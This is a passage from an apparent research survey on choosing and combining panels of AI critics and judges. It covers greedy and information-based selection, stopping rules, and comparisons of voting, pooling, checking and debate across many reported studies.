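The mixed team beat the best single-model team once, tied once and lost four times. Similarly, the nine judges in Kohli's main test only matched their best member. But a developer knows which team is best only after marking the answers, and the mixed team trailed the best team by at most 4.9 points while beating the worst by 9 to 33 points. For someone who can't test the models in advance, mixing them is a decent way to avoid relying on a bad one.

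### When a weaker critic earns its seat

So far, weaker models have mostly done harm in set-ups where their answers could replace or dilute better ones. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (Kotte, 2026) studies a set-up where that can't happen. A main model labels words in a sentence, such as marking "Lisbon" as a place. A second model labels the same words, and the system combines the two models' probabilities to decide which sentences to send to a person. The second model can't change the main model's labels, though a bad one can waste the person's time.

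Kotte tested 576 pairings and compared ways of choosing the second model. The best possible choice set the benchmark, and 82% of its benefit came from picking the model that was most often right on sentences the main model got wrong. Picking the model with the highest overall score captured 69%, about the same as picking at random (70%). The result held on another dataset, which Kotte chose only after settling on the method. There the shares were 89% and 74%, with 76% for a random choice.

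A clearly weaker model could also be useful. A general language model that Kotte prompted with a few examples was less accurate than every model trained for the task. But as a second opinion, it helped as much as a newly trained copy of the main model on one dataset, and more on another.

Differences between critics are a good way to choose among candidates of similar quality, but when the gap in quality is large, overall quality is a safe guide. When Kotte applied the models to 51 other language settings without retraining them, their accuracy varied widely, and the more accurate type of model was the better partner in 50 of the 51. A very weak model is rarely right about anything, including the items that the main model gets wrong.

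Forecasting is another case where the candidates were close in quality. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, combined predictions from five models on 113 yes-or-no questions about world events. They tried every way to divide five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination had two forecasts from a model with extra forecasting training and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

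Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where guessing 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their predictions were so similar that each could replace the other. The researchers chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it and gave no margins of error, so the ranking of the contributions is more believable than their exact sizes.

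A weak critic can also do little harm. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash found only 20.0% of the planted errors when it had the original request, compared with 38.4% for GPT-5.4. But 35.1% of its findings matched a planted error, compared with 28.6% of GPT-5.4's. By the seat-value formula, a critic that reports little and is seldom wrong can be worth including even if it catches only a few additional errors, because it is inexpensive to run and its findings take little effort to check.

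### Why pooling tolerates weak critics better

Suppose a strong critic finds 90 of the 100 errors in a draft. Two weak critics each find 60, and all three miss errors independently.

If the panel keeps only findings that at least two critics report, it keeps about 79 errors, fewer than the 90 that the strong critic found alone. The vote discards about 14 of those 90 because both weak critics missed them, and it adds only about four that the strong critic missed and both weak critics found.

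Pooling the same findings instead gives about 98 errors, because a weak critic can add to the list but can't remove anything. It can also add false alarms. If the strong critic raises 10 and the weak ones 30 each, the list includes up to 70 false alarms, so a checker has to review every finding before the author model acts on it. The checker can be a test, a search for the cited source or another model, but it has to be good. If it wrongly rejects one real finding in ten, the panel ends up with 89 errors, again slightly fewer than the strong critic found alone.

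Jin and Chen tested a check of this kind on the critics that rejected too much. Whenever a critic rejected a program and proposed a fix, their system ran the original and the fixed version through the benchmark's tests and extra tests that GPT-4o wrote. The system overruled the rejection if both versions passed and behaved the same, because the fix was then unnecessary, or if the fix broke a working program. If only the fixed version passed, the rejection stood. If both failed, the critic could try again up to twice.

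| Set of tasks | Correct programs rejected, before the check | After | Faulty programs accepted, before the check | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

These are averages over the five models. The check removed more than half of the wrongful rejections in every set and let through only a few more faulty programs. It benefited from the tests that the benchmarks supplied for each task, which an agent's own panel usually lacks. The extra errors on QuixBugs, which has thinner tests, suggest that without good tests a faulty program can pass and the system then overrules a critic that was right.

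A critic's own rating of its findings can't replace checking them. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, outside reviewers labelled as major or critical 70.0% of their findings that matched a planted error and 54.7% of those that didn't. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real errors that nobody planted, so the labels may be slightly more reliable than they look.

Checking can also recover a right answer that the rest of a group ignores. *M3MAD-Bench* examined 100 failed debates, and in 17 a model had given the right answer but the final step didn't choose it. Checking would probably have helped less in the 65 debates where the models reinforced one another's mistakes, because a check can reject a wrong answer without supplying the right one.

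### Testing critics on the job

Solo scores couldn't tell Bui and Mai's two reviewers apart, so a developer needs to test critics on the job they will do. The expensive part is establishing the right answers. Bui and Mai therefore designed an audit that looks up only as many as it needs to choose between keeping the drafts and using one of the reviewers:

1. Every reviewer reviews the whole batch.
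2. The developer sets aside the items where the draft and all the reviewers give the same answer, since these can't affect the ranking.
3. The developer looks up the right answer to one of the remaining items and scores the draft and every reviewer on it. The audit picks the item most likely to settle the choice.
4. For each option, the developer works out how far any rival could still get ahead if every remaining answer went the rival's way. When one option can't fall behind by more than a tolerance set in advance, the audit stops and selects it.

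Suppose a draft and a reviewer disagree on 10 of 100 items, and a developer looks up the correct answers to six of those 10. The reviewer was right on five, and both were wrong on the sixth. Even if the draft is right on all four remaining items, the reviewer will still have the higher score, so the developer needs to look up only six answers instead of 100.

On batches of 700 questions, with a tolerance of seven answers, the audit required the developer to look up 223 answers on average, compared with 599 in random order. Bui and Mai then used each selected option on 1,000 new questions. Averaged over four author models, 79.7% of the final answers were right, compared with 76.8% when they chose reviewers by solo accuracy. Looking up all 700 answers and comparing the reviewed versions gave 80.0%, so the better choices came from comparing reviewed versions, while the audit reduced the number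 of answers needed. For two of the four author models, the audit selected no reviewer and kept the original answers.

The audit made no difference in a second experiment, where one small model checked numerical reports under three sets of instructions. Choosing by solo accuracy and choosing by audit both gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, because none of the options was much better than the others.

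An audit that only ranks the options can also make bad ones look acceptable. In a third experiment, Bui and Mai compared two ways of producing a figure for 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The two methods gave different figures for only five reports. Bui and Mai recalculated those five and found both methods wrong on all of them, which proved that the methods were equally accurate. When they recalculated all 48, they found that each method was right on only eight.

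## How can members be picked from a pool of candidates?

Suppose a draft contains nine planted errors and three candidates have reviewed it. Critic A finds errors 1 to 6, B finds 1 to 5, and C finds 7 to 9. A and C together find all nine. A developer who picks the two critics with the best individual scores gets A and B, which together find only six because B finds nothing that A misses.

A developer choosing two critics from three candidates can compare all three possible pairs, but forty candidates form 658,008 panels of five and about 848 million panels of ten. Comparing that many is slow, and it is infeasible if a model must merge the panel's findings for every comparison. Developers therefore usually build a panel step by step.

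### Greedy selection for coverage

Greedy selection adds one critic at a time, always the candidate that finds the most errors the panel still misses. In the example, it takes A first. B would then find no new errors and C would find three, so it takes C next.

Greedy selection doesn't always produce the best panel. Suppose D finds errors 1 to 4, E finds 5 to 8, and F finds 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. It starts with F, adds E and covers seven errors, but D and E cover all eight.

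There is a limit to how far it can fall short. Suppose the best possible panel of three covers 90 errors. Its three members find all 90 between them, so at least one finds 30 or more, and the first greedy choice is at least that good. That leaves a gap of at most 60. Some member of the best panel would close at least a third of it, so the second greedy choice cuts the gap to 40 or less, and the third cuts it to about 27. The greedy panel therefore covers at least 63 errors, or 70% of the best possible. For a panel of k critics the guaranteed share is

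1 − (1 − 1/k)^k

which is 75% for two critics and falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as the panel grows. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast method can guarantee more than 63% in general, as Neoh, Teh and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback*.

The argument relies on two properties of coverage. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) states that adding a critic never lowers coverage, and that a critic never adds more coverage after other members have joined the panel than before, a property called submodularity. The 63% guarantee also holds when critics have different prices and the developer has a fixed budget. The method in *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (2026) tries every starting set of up to three candidates, extends each with whichever candidate adds the most coverage per unit of cost, and keeps the best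 result.

Neoh and colleagues also reduce the amount of testing, using an identity:

gain in coverage = share of errors the panel misses × share of those that the candidate finds

If a panel misses 20% of errors and a candidate finds 30% of those, adding the candidate raises coverage by six percentage points. The panel's miss rate is the same for every candidate, so the developer can compare candidates using only the errors the panel misses, and can drop the weak ones early. In the first example, after choosing A, the developer needs to test the other candidates only on errors 7, 8 and 9. This saves less work when one long draft contains many errors, because a critic has to read the whole draft.

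Their formulas also give a worst case of about 1,700 test cases for picking three critics from ten by comparing all 120 panels, with 95% confidence that the chosen panel's coverage is within ten points of the best panel's. Far fewer cases are enough when the candidates differ a lot, but 30 planted errors are too few to separate candidates of similar quality.

### Votes and false alarms break the guarantee

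If the panel keeps only errors that at least two critics report, a panel of just A or just B keeps none, but a panel of both keeps five. B is therefore worth more after A has joined, which is the opposite of what the guarantee requires. Greedy selection has no basis for its first choice, because every critic alone contributes nothing. Adding a critic can also make a majority vote less accurate.

False alarms cause a different problem. Suppose each one cancels out the value of finding one error. Critic G finds errors 1 to 10 but raises four false alarms, so it is worth six. H finds errors 1 to 5, J finds 6 to 10, and neither raises a false alarm, so each is worth five. Greedy selection takes G first, and then neither H nor J adds anything. The total stays at six, which is 60% of the ten that H and J are worth together and below the 75% guarantee for two critics.

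*When More Foundation Models Means Less* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee for greedy selection, 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible value, when a panel's value never falls as members join but only partly follows diminishing returns. γ measures how closely the value follows diminishing returns. It is 1 for coverage, and a γ of 0.5 guarantees only 39%. Developers rarely know γ, so greedy selection is a reasonable first attempt that needs testing.

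### Choosing by information about the right answer

For panels that give yes-or-no verdicts, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) replaces coverage with mutual information, which measures how much the members' verdicts reduce uncertainty about the right answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, the uncertainty starts at one bit, and a critic that is right 80% of the time removes 0.28 bits of it.

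If a critic's errors don't depend on whether the right answer is "yes" or "no", its contribution to a panel has three parts:

gain = information about the answer − overlap with the panel's verdicts + overlap with the panel's errors

Two good critics often agree because both are right, so subtracting all their agreement penalises them too much. Rewarding overlapping errors seems odd, but it helps offset that penalty. The table shows what a second critic adds to the first when each is right 80% of the time.

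| Second critic | Information about the answer | Overlap of verdicts | Overlap of errors | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Errs independently | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Never wrong on the same item | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

In the last row the error patterns are linked, and the link is useful: whenever the two critics agree, they are right.

The method works as follows:

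1. Every candidate answers questions with known answers.
2. The panel starts with the model whose answers carry the most information.
3. For each remaining candidate, the developer counts how often each combination of verdicts occurred with each right answer, and calculates how many bits the candidate would add.
4. The candidate with the largest gain joins, and the process repeats until the panel is full.
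5. On a new question, the panel gives the answer that was right more often when its members gave the same combination of verdicts before.

Turkmen and colleagues proved that if models erred independently, this method and picking the most accurate models would produce equally good panels. Any advantage of this method must therefore come from correlated errors.

One study tested 12 models, including GPT-5-chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 4,183 medical exam questions. Each question became two yes-or-no questions, one proposing the right answer and one a wrong answer. The study used 80% of the data to choose panels and 20% to test them. Panels of five chosen by information were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The first four models chosen by accuracy were all from OpenAI. In one run, the information method chose two OpenAI models and then one each from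 Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. A version of the information method without the error term chose models that were only 66% or 67% accurate as its second and third members, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

On general-knowledge questions, panels of six were wrong 14.1% of the time when chosen by information and 14.9% when chosen by accuracy, a small gain. In the run whose selections the paper lists, GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% of the medical questions, and adding four models lowered that by only about half a point.

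Turkmen and colleagues also explain why larger panels stop improving. In their model, each critic has a score for each item, made up of a shared part U, which reflects how hard the item is for all of them, and a private part. The critic errs when its score falls below a threshold. With very many critics the private parts average out, and the panel errs whenever U alone is low enough to make most of them err. If every critic has accuracy α and every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the error rate approaches

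Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For the medical questions ρ averaged 0.55. At that correlation, critics that are each wrong 20% of the time can never get below 12.8% together, however many join. Lowering ρ to 0.3 would lower the floor to 6.2%. The model can't represent every panel, since in it a larger group never does worse than one member, unlike the earlier critics that shared a hard half of the items.

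### Complementing the model that writes the final answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, argue that when another model (the "summariser") combines the panel's output, developers should choose members to suit that model. In their extreme example, the right answer is "yes" when an odd number of three clues are "yes". The summariser has one clue, and two candidates each have one of the others. Either candidate alone looks useless, and selecting by accuracy, disagreement or information about the answer would favour two other candidates that are each right 80% of the time. Yet only the pair with the missing clues lets the summariser answer every question correctly.

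Zhang and colleagues propose three methods, each of which uses a few hundred questions with known answers.

- Model-first greedy tests each model by giving its answers, together with those of the members already chosen, to the summariser. It spreads the model's different prompts at random over the questions, picks the model with the best results and then picks that model's best prompt.
- Truth-prediction greedy trains a small program to predict the right answer from the members' answers. It picks members that improve the prediction and never calls the summariser.
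- Oracle-surrogate greedy first estimates how often the summariser is right when none, one, two or more of its inputs are right. It then picks members that should give the best results by those estimates.

The last two methods evaluate each candidate in a full-size team, with random members filling the empty places, because a model that helps a team of two can hurt a team of five.

The experiments combined eight models with five prompts each to make 40 candidates, then used 400 questions to choose five of the candidates. The table gives the summariser's accuracy on other questions, first with all eight models available and then without the strongest.

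| Answers given to the summariser | Competition mathematics | Causal reasoning | Academic subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 65.8%; 62.1% | 80.1%; 79.0% | 72.4%; 68.7% |
| Five most accurate | 37.7%; 36.4% | 77.7%; 78.0% | 74.6%; 66.6% |
| Varied, above a minimum accuracy | 48.3%; 46.8% | 74.2%; 76.5% | 68.3%; 66.9% |
| Truth-prediction greedy | 61.1%; 52.2% | 76.2%; 76.1% | 75.5%; 67.8% |
| Oracle-surrogate greedy | 60.7%; 49.7% | 75.2%; 76.5% | 76.5%; 68.7% |
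| Model-first greedy | 65.4%; 63.2% | 81.2%; 80.2% | 73.8%; 71.1% |

Model-first greedy was among the best two of the ten methods tested in five of the six columns of results. The very large gap in mathematics is probably due in large part to the summariser, Aya Expanse 32B, an older open model. In the other four subjects, model-first greedy beat the five most accurate candidates by two to five points in three and lost by about one point in the fourth. It needed 16,000 calls to the summariser to choose the panel, compared with 1,200 for oracle-surrogate greedy.

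On a review panel, the author model that revises the draft plays a similar role. A developer could score candidates by the errors left in the revised draft instead of the errors on the list, because a finding doesn't help if the author model can't act on it.

### Swapping out redundant strong judges

The five most accurate judges are a natural starting point, and changing one or two of them may be enough. Li and colleagues tested this in their study of 32 judges, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. They used the three sentence tests from Kohli's study and a fourth data set, with a partly different group of 32 models, that asks whether online comments are toxic. Their method has four steps:

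1. Take the five or seven judges with the best individual accuracy.
2. List every panel that differs from this one by one or two members. For five judges there are 3,645.
3. Keep the panels whose majority vote is more accurate than the original panel's.
4. Choose the one with the largest effective size, which is the participation ratio converted into an equivalent number of randomly drawn human labellers.

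| Data set | Judges | Starting accuracy | Change in points | Starting effective size | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 5 | 73.3% | +0.80 | 2.73 | +27.6% |
| MNLI | 7 | 72.2% | +0.20 | 3.09 | +24.8% |
| SNLI | 5 | 86.9% | +0.25 | 2.50 | +56.0% |
| SNLI | 7 | 85.9% | +1.10 | 2.76 | +52.3% |
| AlphaNLI | 5 | 93.8% | +0.20 | 2.65 | +43.9% |
| AlphaNLI | 7 | 93.9% | +0.10 | 2.89 | +43.0% |
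| Toxic comments | 5 | 68.5% | +0.30 | 1.72 | +51.6% |
| Toxic comments | 7 | 68.6% | +0.10 | 1.84 | +41.9% |

The dropped judges ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. On SNLI, for example, the best panel of five replaced the most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the fourth, Qwen3.8-max, with the 30th, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the last, DeepSeek V3.2. Although the dropped judges were more accurate individually, they had mostly made the same mistakes as each other.

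Li and colleagues chose the panels and scored them on the same items. A gain of 0.1 points is about one item in 1,000, so it could easily be luck. They then repeated the search on the full data sets of about 1,500 items each, with six of the models replaced. Effective size still rose by 24% to 48%, but accuracy rose by only 0.03 to 0.26 points. This second search didn't test the panels on new items either. The gain in diversity is therefore much more believable than the gain in accuracy.

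### Choosing critics afresh for each item

A fixed panel uses the same critics for every item, even though a critic that judges short answers well may judge long ones poorly. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Jury-on-Demand, a Wells Fargo system that picks a new panel for each item. Ten models scored summaries, and answers based on retrieved documents, for relevance, completeness and groundedness (whether the source supports the text). Human experts had scored the same items.

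1. For each judge, the researchers marked every past score as good if it came within a set distance of the expert's, and bad otherwise.
2. They trained a separate program for each judge and each type of score to predict which it would be. The program uses features of the text, such as length, readability and topic.
3. For a new item, the system predicts every judge's reliability and picks the judges with the highest predictions.
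4. It averages their scores, giving more weight to the judges it expects to be more reliable.

The researchers used 60% of the data for training, 20% for choosing settings such as panel size, and 20% for the final test, and repeated this ten times. They measured agreement with the experts' rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the groundedness of answers, Jury-on-Demand scored 0.68, compared with 0.65 for a fixed weighted average, 0.63 for the best single judge, and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges. Fixed weights alone would therefore have given about 0.07 of the 0.10 gain over the plain average, and choosing judges afresh added about 0.03.

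The programs detected real differences between judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as other judges on short answers but much worse on long ones, and the system rarely chose it for long answers. But because the system predicts each judge's reliability separately, it can fill a panel with near-copies that are all good at the same thing. It also needs human scores for training, and what it learned transferred only partly to new subjects.

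A simpler approach sorts items into types and calls a specialist judge only for certain types. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, call a judge a complement if it improves the panel overall, a specialist if it helps on one type of item, and a copy if it does neither. A judge's role depends on the rest of the panel, so a useful judge can become a copy when a similar one joins. The system must recognise an item's type before it calls the specialist, which rules out the ideal type, "items where the draft is wrong", because nobody can identify those in advance. *JuryProbe* (2026) routes items by risk instead, sending "accept" verdicts for a check against evidence when the judges seem likely to share a mistake.

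### How many critics are enough?

For verdicts and scores, most of the benefit comes from the first few members. Turkmen and colleagues' panels did best with four to six models, and Jury-on-Demand with about five to eight judges. Chen, Ji and colleagues' *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) had small models score answers to pick the best one. A panel of four judges averaged 67.4% across four tests, compared with 66.4% for the best single judge. Li and colleagues estimated that going from 32 judges to 64 similar ones would add the equivalent of only 0.04 to 0.12 human labellers.

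Performance can also fall as a panel grows. In Turkmen and colleagues' study, the error rate on general-knowledge questions rose to 17.1% when the panel included all 13 models. Thirteen yes-or-no verdicts can combine in 8,192 ways, and there were only 8,000 questions to learn from, so many of the combinations were new or rare.

Pooled findings seem to level off more slowly. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) combined up to eight independent readings of the same code and counted a fault as found if any reading flagged it. Each reading added fewer new faults than the one before, but the curve did not flatten enough to pass the researchers' preset test, so they reported no limit. They also reported the false-alarm rate with every coverage figure.

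A panel that has stopped improving may still gain from a different kind of reviewer. *PRISM* (2026) describes a case where four human reviewers together found 14 valid flaws in one scientific paper and an AI reviewer also found 14, with almost no overlap, though this is only a single case.

Zhu and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule: add a judge only if

reduction in error on validation items − weight × cost of the judge > threshold

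The threshold is 0.005 in squared error. One part of the labelled data is used to train the system to interpret the judges' outputs, a second to decide whether another judge is worth adding, and a third to test the finished panel.

| Task | Best single judge | All judges | Chosen panel | Average calls per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows instructions better | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 of 7 |
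| Is a response unsafe | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.3 of 7 |
| Which answer people prefer | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1 of 7 |
| Is a mathematical answer right | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 of 5 |

The rule chose only one judge for people's preferences and stopped adding judges too early for mathematics. The table understates how well large panels can do. When Zhu and colleagues used better methods to combine all the judges' outputs, the full panel had a lower squared error than the chosen panel in nine of ten comparisons. The rule is therefore mainly a way to save money. It also considers one judge at a time, so it can stop before finding two that help only as a pair.

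### A procedure for a developer

1. Collect work like the agent's, with known errors of many kinds. Use real past errors where possible and plant others. Include sound work to measure false alarms.
2. Divide the pieces of work into three sets: one for choosing members, one for deciding when to stop and one for the final test. Keep all the errors from one draft in the same set.
3. Run every candidate several times on the first set, and record which errors it finds and which false alarms it raises.
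4. Score panels the way the agent will use them. For pooled findings, use coverage minus the cost of false alarms. For a vote, calculate the vote. If another model merges the findings, run that model.
5. Add critics greedily, then try replacing one or two members with candidates left out, because greedy selection can't undo an early choice.
6. Stop when the gain on the second set, minus the running cost, falls below a threshold fixed in advance.
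7. Run the finished panel once on the third set. Compare it with the most accurate critics and with repeated runs of the best one, at the same cost.

The last step only works if the developer doesn't switch panels after seeing the held-out results. Bui and Mai fixed each choice before opening the held-out answers and did not switch to options that looked better on them. A small difference between panels may also be due to chance. Suppose the chosen panel finds 80 of 100 held-out errors and a simpler panel finds 75, with ten errors found only by the first and five only by the second. If the panels were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 30% of the time.

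This procedure tunes the panel to errors someone thought to plant, and a held-out test can't reveal this weakness if its errors came from the same source. *RTLReviewBench* found that testing reviewers on artificial faults in chip designs hid the bugs they missed, and it recommends using real defects where possible. The evidence from software testing is mixed. According to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), models whose tests catch more planted faults often catch more real bugs too, but only when the original code is sound. People usually ask for a review because the code may already contain a bug, and in that case the planted-fault method doesn't apply.

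In the shop example, a developer might plant wrong totals, missing weeks and faulty trends in past plans, but never include a plan that answers the wrong question. The critic that reads the whole conversation would then find nothing new, and the procedure would drop it. To prevent this, the developer can reserve a place on the panel for a critic that checks an important assumption, even if that critic scores nothing in the test. The developer can also add every real error found later to the test used in the next round of selection.

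## How should the critics' findings be combined?

A rule that keeps only findings that at least two critics report can delete a finding that only one critic had the information to make. Suppose a developer gives one critic the whole conversation with the retail chain, and that critic reports that the chain never asked whether to close the shop. The other critics haven't seen the conversation, so none of them reports this, and the rule deletes the finding.

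Critics that read one another's reports may also drop findings that no other critic shares, and a model that shortens the combined list may favour findings from models like itself. Either effect would make the panel's findings less varied. The table compares four procedures for combining findings.

| Procedure | Real error that one critic reports | False alarm that one critic raises | False alarm that most critics raise | Extra work |
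|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Lost | Removed | Stays | None |
| Pooling everything | Stays | Stays | Stays | The author model handles a long list |
| Pooling, then checking | Stays if the checker confirms it | Goes if the checker rejects it | Goes if the checker rejects it | One or more checks per finding |
| Discussion | May disappear if the critic gives way | May disappear or spread | Probably stays | Several more rounds of reading |

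### Counting reports

In the earlier hypothetical draft, ten of the 100 functions are faulty. Each of three critics finds 60% of the faults and wrongly flags 10% of the sound functions, independently of the others.

| Critics that report the problem | Real faults | False alarms | Share of findings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.9 | 21.9 | 12% |
| Two | 4.3 | 2.4 | 64% |
| Three | 2.2 | 0.1 | 96% |

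The number of reports a finding receives is good evidence of whether it is real, but keeping only findings with at least two reports discards 2.9 of the 9.4 faults that the panel found. If fixing a fault is worth £100 and each check costs £10, checking every finding with only one report gains about £290 and costs about £250, so it is only just worthwhile.

The calculation assumes that all three critics could have found every fault. When only one critic has the evidence for a fault, the others' silence doesn't show whether that critic is right. Counting reports as votes treats a critic that never looked at a problem the same as one that looked and found nothing wrong. Giving accurate critics more weight doesn't fix this or correct for correlated errors.

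### Letting the critics discuss

In a discussion, the critic that read the conversation could tell the others what was asked for in the chain. But models that read one another's answers often abandon correct ones.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of ten copies of one small model. Each copy answered a question and revised its answer in two more rounds, and then the team voted. In the debate condition, each copy saw the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the second condition, each copy saw reasoning about unrelated problems, and in the third, only its own previous answer. The test of Qwen on mathematics used 1,017 problems, and every other test used 100 questions.

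| Questions and model | One answer, no revision | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Academic subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Academic subjects, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
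| Academic subjects, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate scored lower than revising alone in all six tests, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Even reasoning about unrelated problems led to better results than debate in five of the six tests.

Debate also made the copies seem too certain. On academic subjects, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen copies agreed with the team's answer after a debate, compared with 81.7% when they revised alone, but the team was right less often after debate. On mathematics, Ministral copies abandoned 70.0% of their right answers after reading the others' work. At the end, at least one of the ten copies had the right answer to 53.0% of the problems, but the vote picked it for only 20.7%. On academic subjects, the gaps between these two measures were as large as 24 points,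 but they mean less because ten guesses at a four-option question will often include the right answer.

When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the sampling temperature, teams of Qwen copies gave more varied first answers to mathematics problems, but the copies then adopted the most common answer slightly more often.

Those teams varied only through randomness. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested groups of different models. In each of five runs, three agents answered 100 questions, then spent two rounds reading one another's reasoning and revising their answers. The table shows majority-vote accuracy before and after discussion.

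| Group | Common sense | Academic subjects | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
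| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

Accuracy fell in 15 of these 21 comparisons and rose in six, for an average change of −2.0 points. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

Discussion corrected some errors, raising the score of the group with one of each model by 5.6 points on academic subjects. But GPT-4o-mini still scored higher alone, at 82.6%, so discussion recovered only part of what the group lost when two weaker models outvoted a stronger one. In five of the six cases where discussion helped, the group still did worse than its best member alone.

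A model was most likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when no other model agreed with it. A critic is in the same position when no other critic has made its finding. Telling the models to maximise a reward for correct answers didn't reduce these switches.

Discussion worked better when the more capable agents had more influence. Das and Roy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error*, formed groups from four families of open models and varied which agents the others gave more weight to. Giving the more capable agents more weight raised accuracy by 3.5 points on school mathematics and 5.0 on academic questions, but only 0.1 on graduate-level science. Giving the less capable ones more weight lowered it by 2.8, 5.4 and 0.8 points. Mixed groups without this weighting gained between 0.2 and 2.0 points on these tests and kept only 35% of their initial diversity. Das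 and Roy also cite Choi and colleagues, who found that voting alone explains much of the improvement credited to debate.

A developer could give the best critics more influence, but would first have to measure which are best. Even then, a critic that is usually weak may be the only one that is right about a particular finding. Discussion among critics probably helps most when they have different evidence, as the agents did in Li, Tao and colleagues' forecasting experiments.

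The evidence supports having every critic submit its findings before it sees anyone else's. Most of the models in these experiments were small or old, and the questions had one right answer, so current critics may conform less when they discuss a list of findings. But this adds almost no work, and it preserves the original reports if a later discussion goes wrong.

### Pooling and shortening the list

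Pooling every finding keeps those that only one critic raised, but it produces a long list. Parsa and Rezaei (2026) studied this problem in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, using papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They split the human reviews of ten papers into 178 concerns. DeepSeek V4 Flash then wrote 512 concerns about each paper without seeing the reviews.

When the model wrote concerns in independent batches, it covered 80 of the 178 human concerns (44.9%), and only 12.8% of its concerns were distinct. In a second version, the system rejected repeats, gave the model a list of concerns to avoid and continued until it had 512 different ones. This covered 140 human concerns (78.7%), or 84.9% when weighted by seriousness, but used 5.2 times as many tokens. Seeing earlier findings helped because the model had to avoid repeating them, not decide whether to agree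 with them. A panel could do the same in a second round, after every critic has submitted its own report.

Few people would want to read 512 comments on a paper, so Parsa and Rezaei also tried to cut a pool of 256 concerns per paper to 32.

| Concerns in the report | Weighted coverage of human concerns | Share that match a human concern |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 79.3% | 5.1% |
| Best possible 32, chosen with the human reviews in hand | 79.3% | 40.6% |
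| 32 chosen by Kimi-K3 | 44.2% | 20.6% |
| 32 chosen by Qwen3.8 | 40.2% | 19.1% |

A list of 32 concerns can hold everything useful in the pool, but the models that chose from the pool lost 35 to 39 points. They still did much better than random selection, which would match a human concern about 5% of the time. Grouping similar concerns caused little of the loss, since the best concern from each group would have kept 75.5%. The models mostly erred when choosing a concern within a group. In about half of the groups that contained a match, only one member matched, so a merging step that keeps the wrong wording can lose the match.

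Shortening the list can also remove the panel's variety. GPT-5.6 Sol chose its own concerns 319 times out of 320 when selecting from pools written by several models, with the models' names hidden. Sol also decided which concerns matched the human ones, so the study can't show whether Sol's concerns were better or Sol was just biased toward them.

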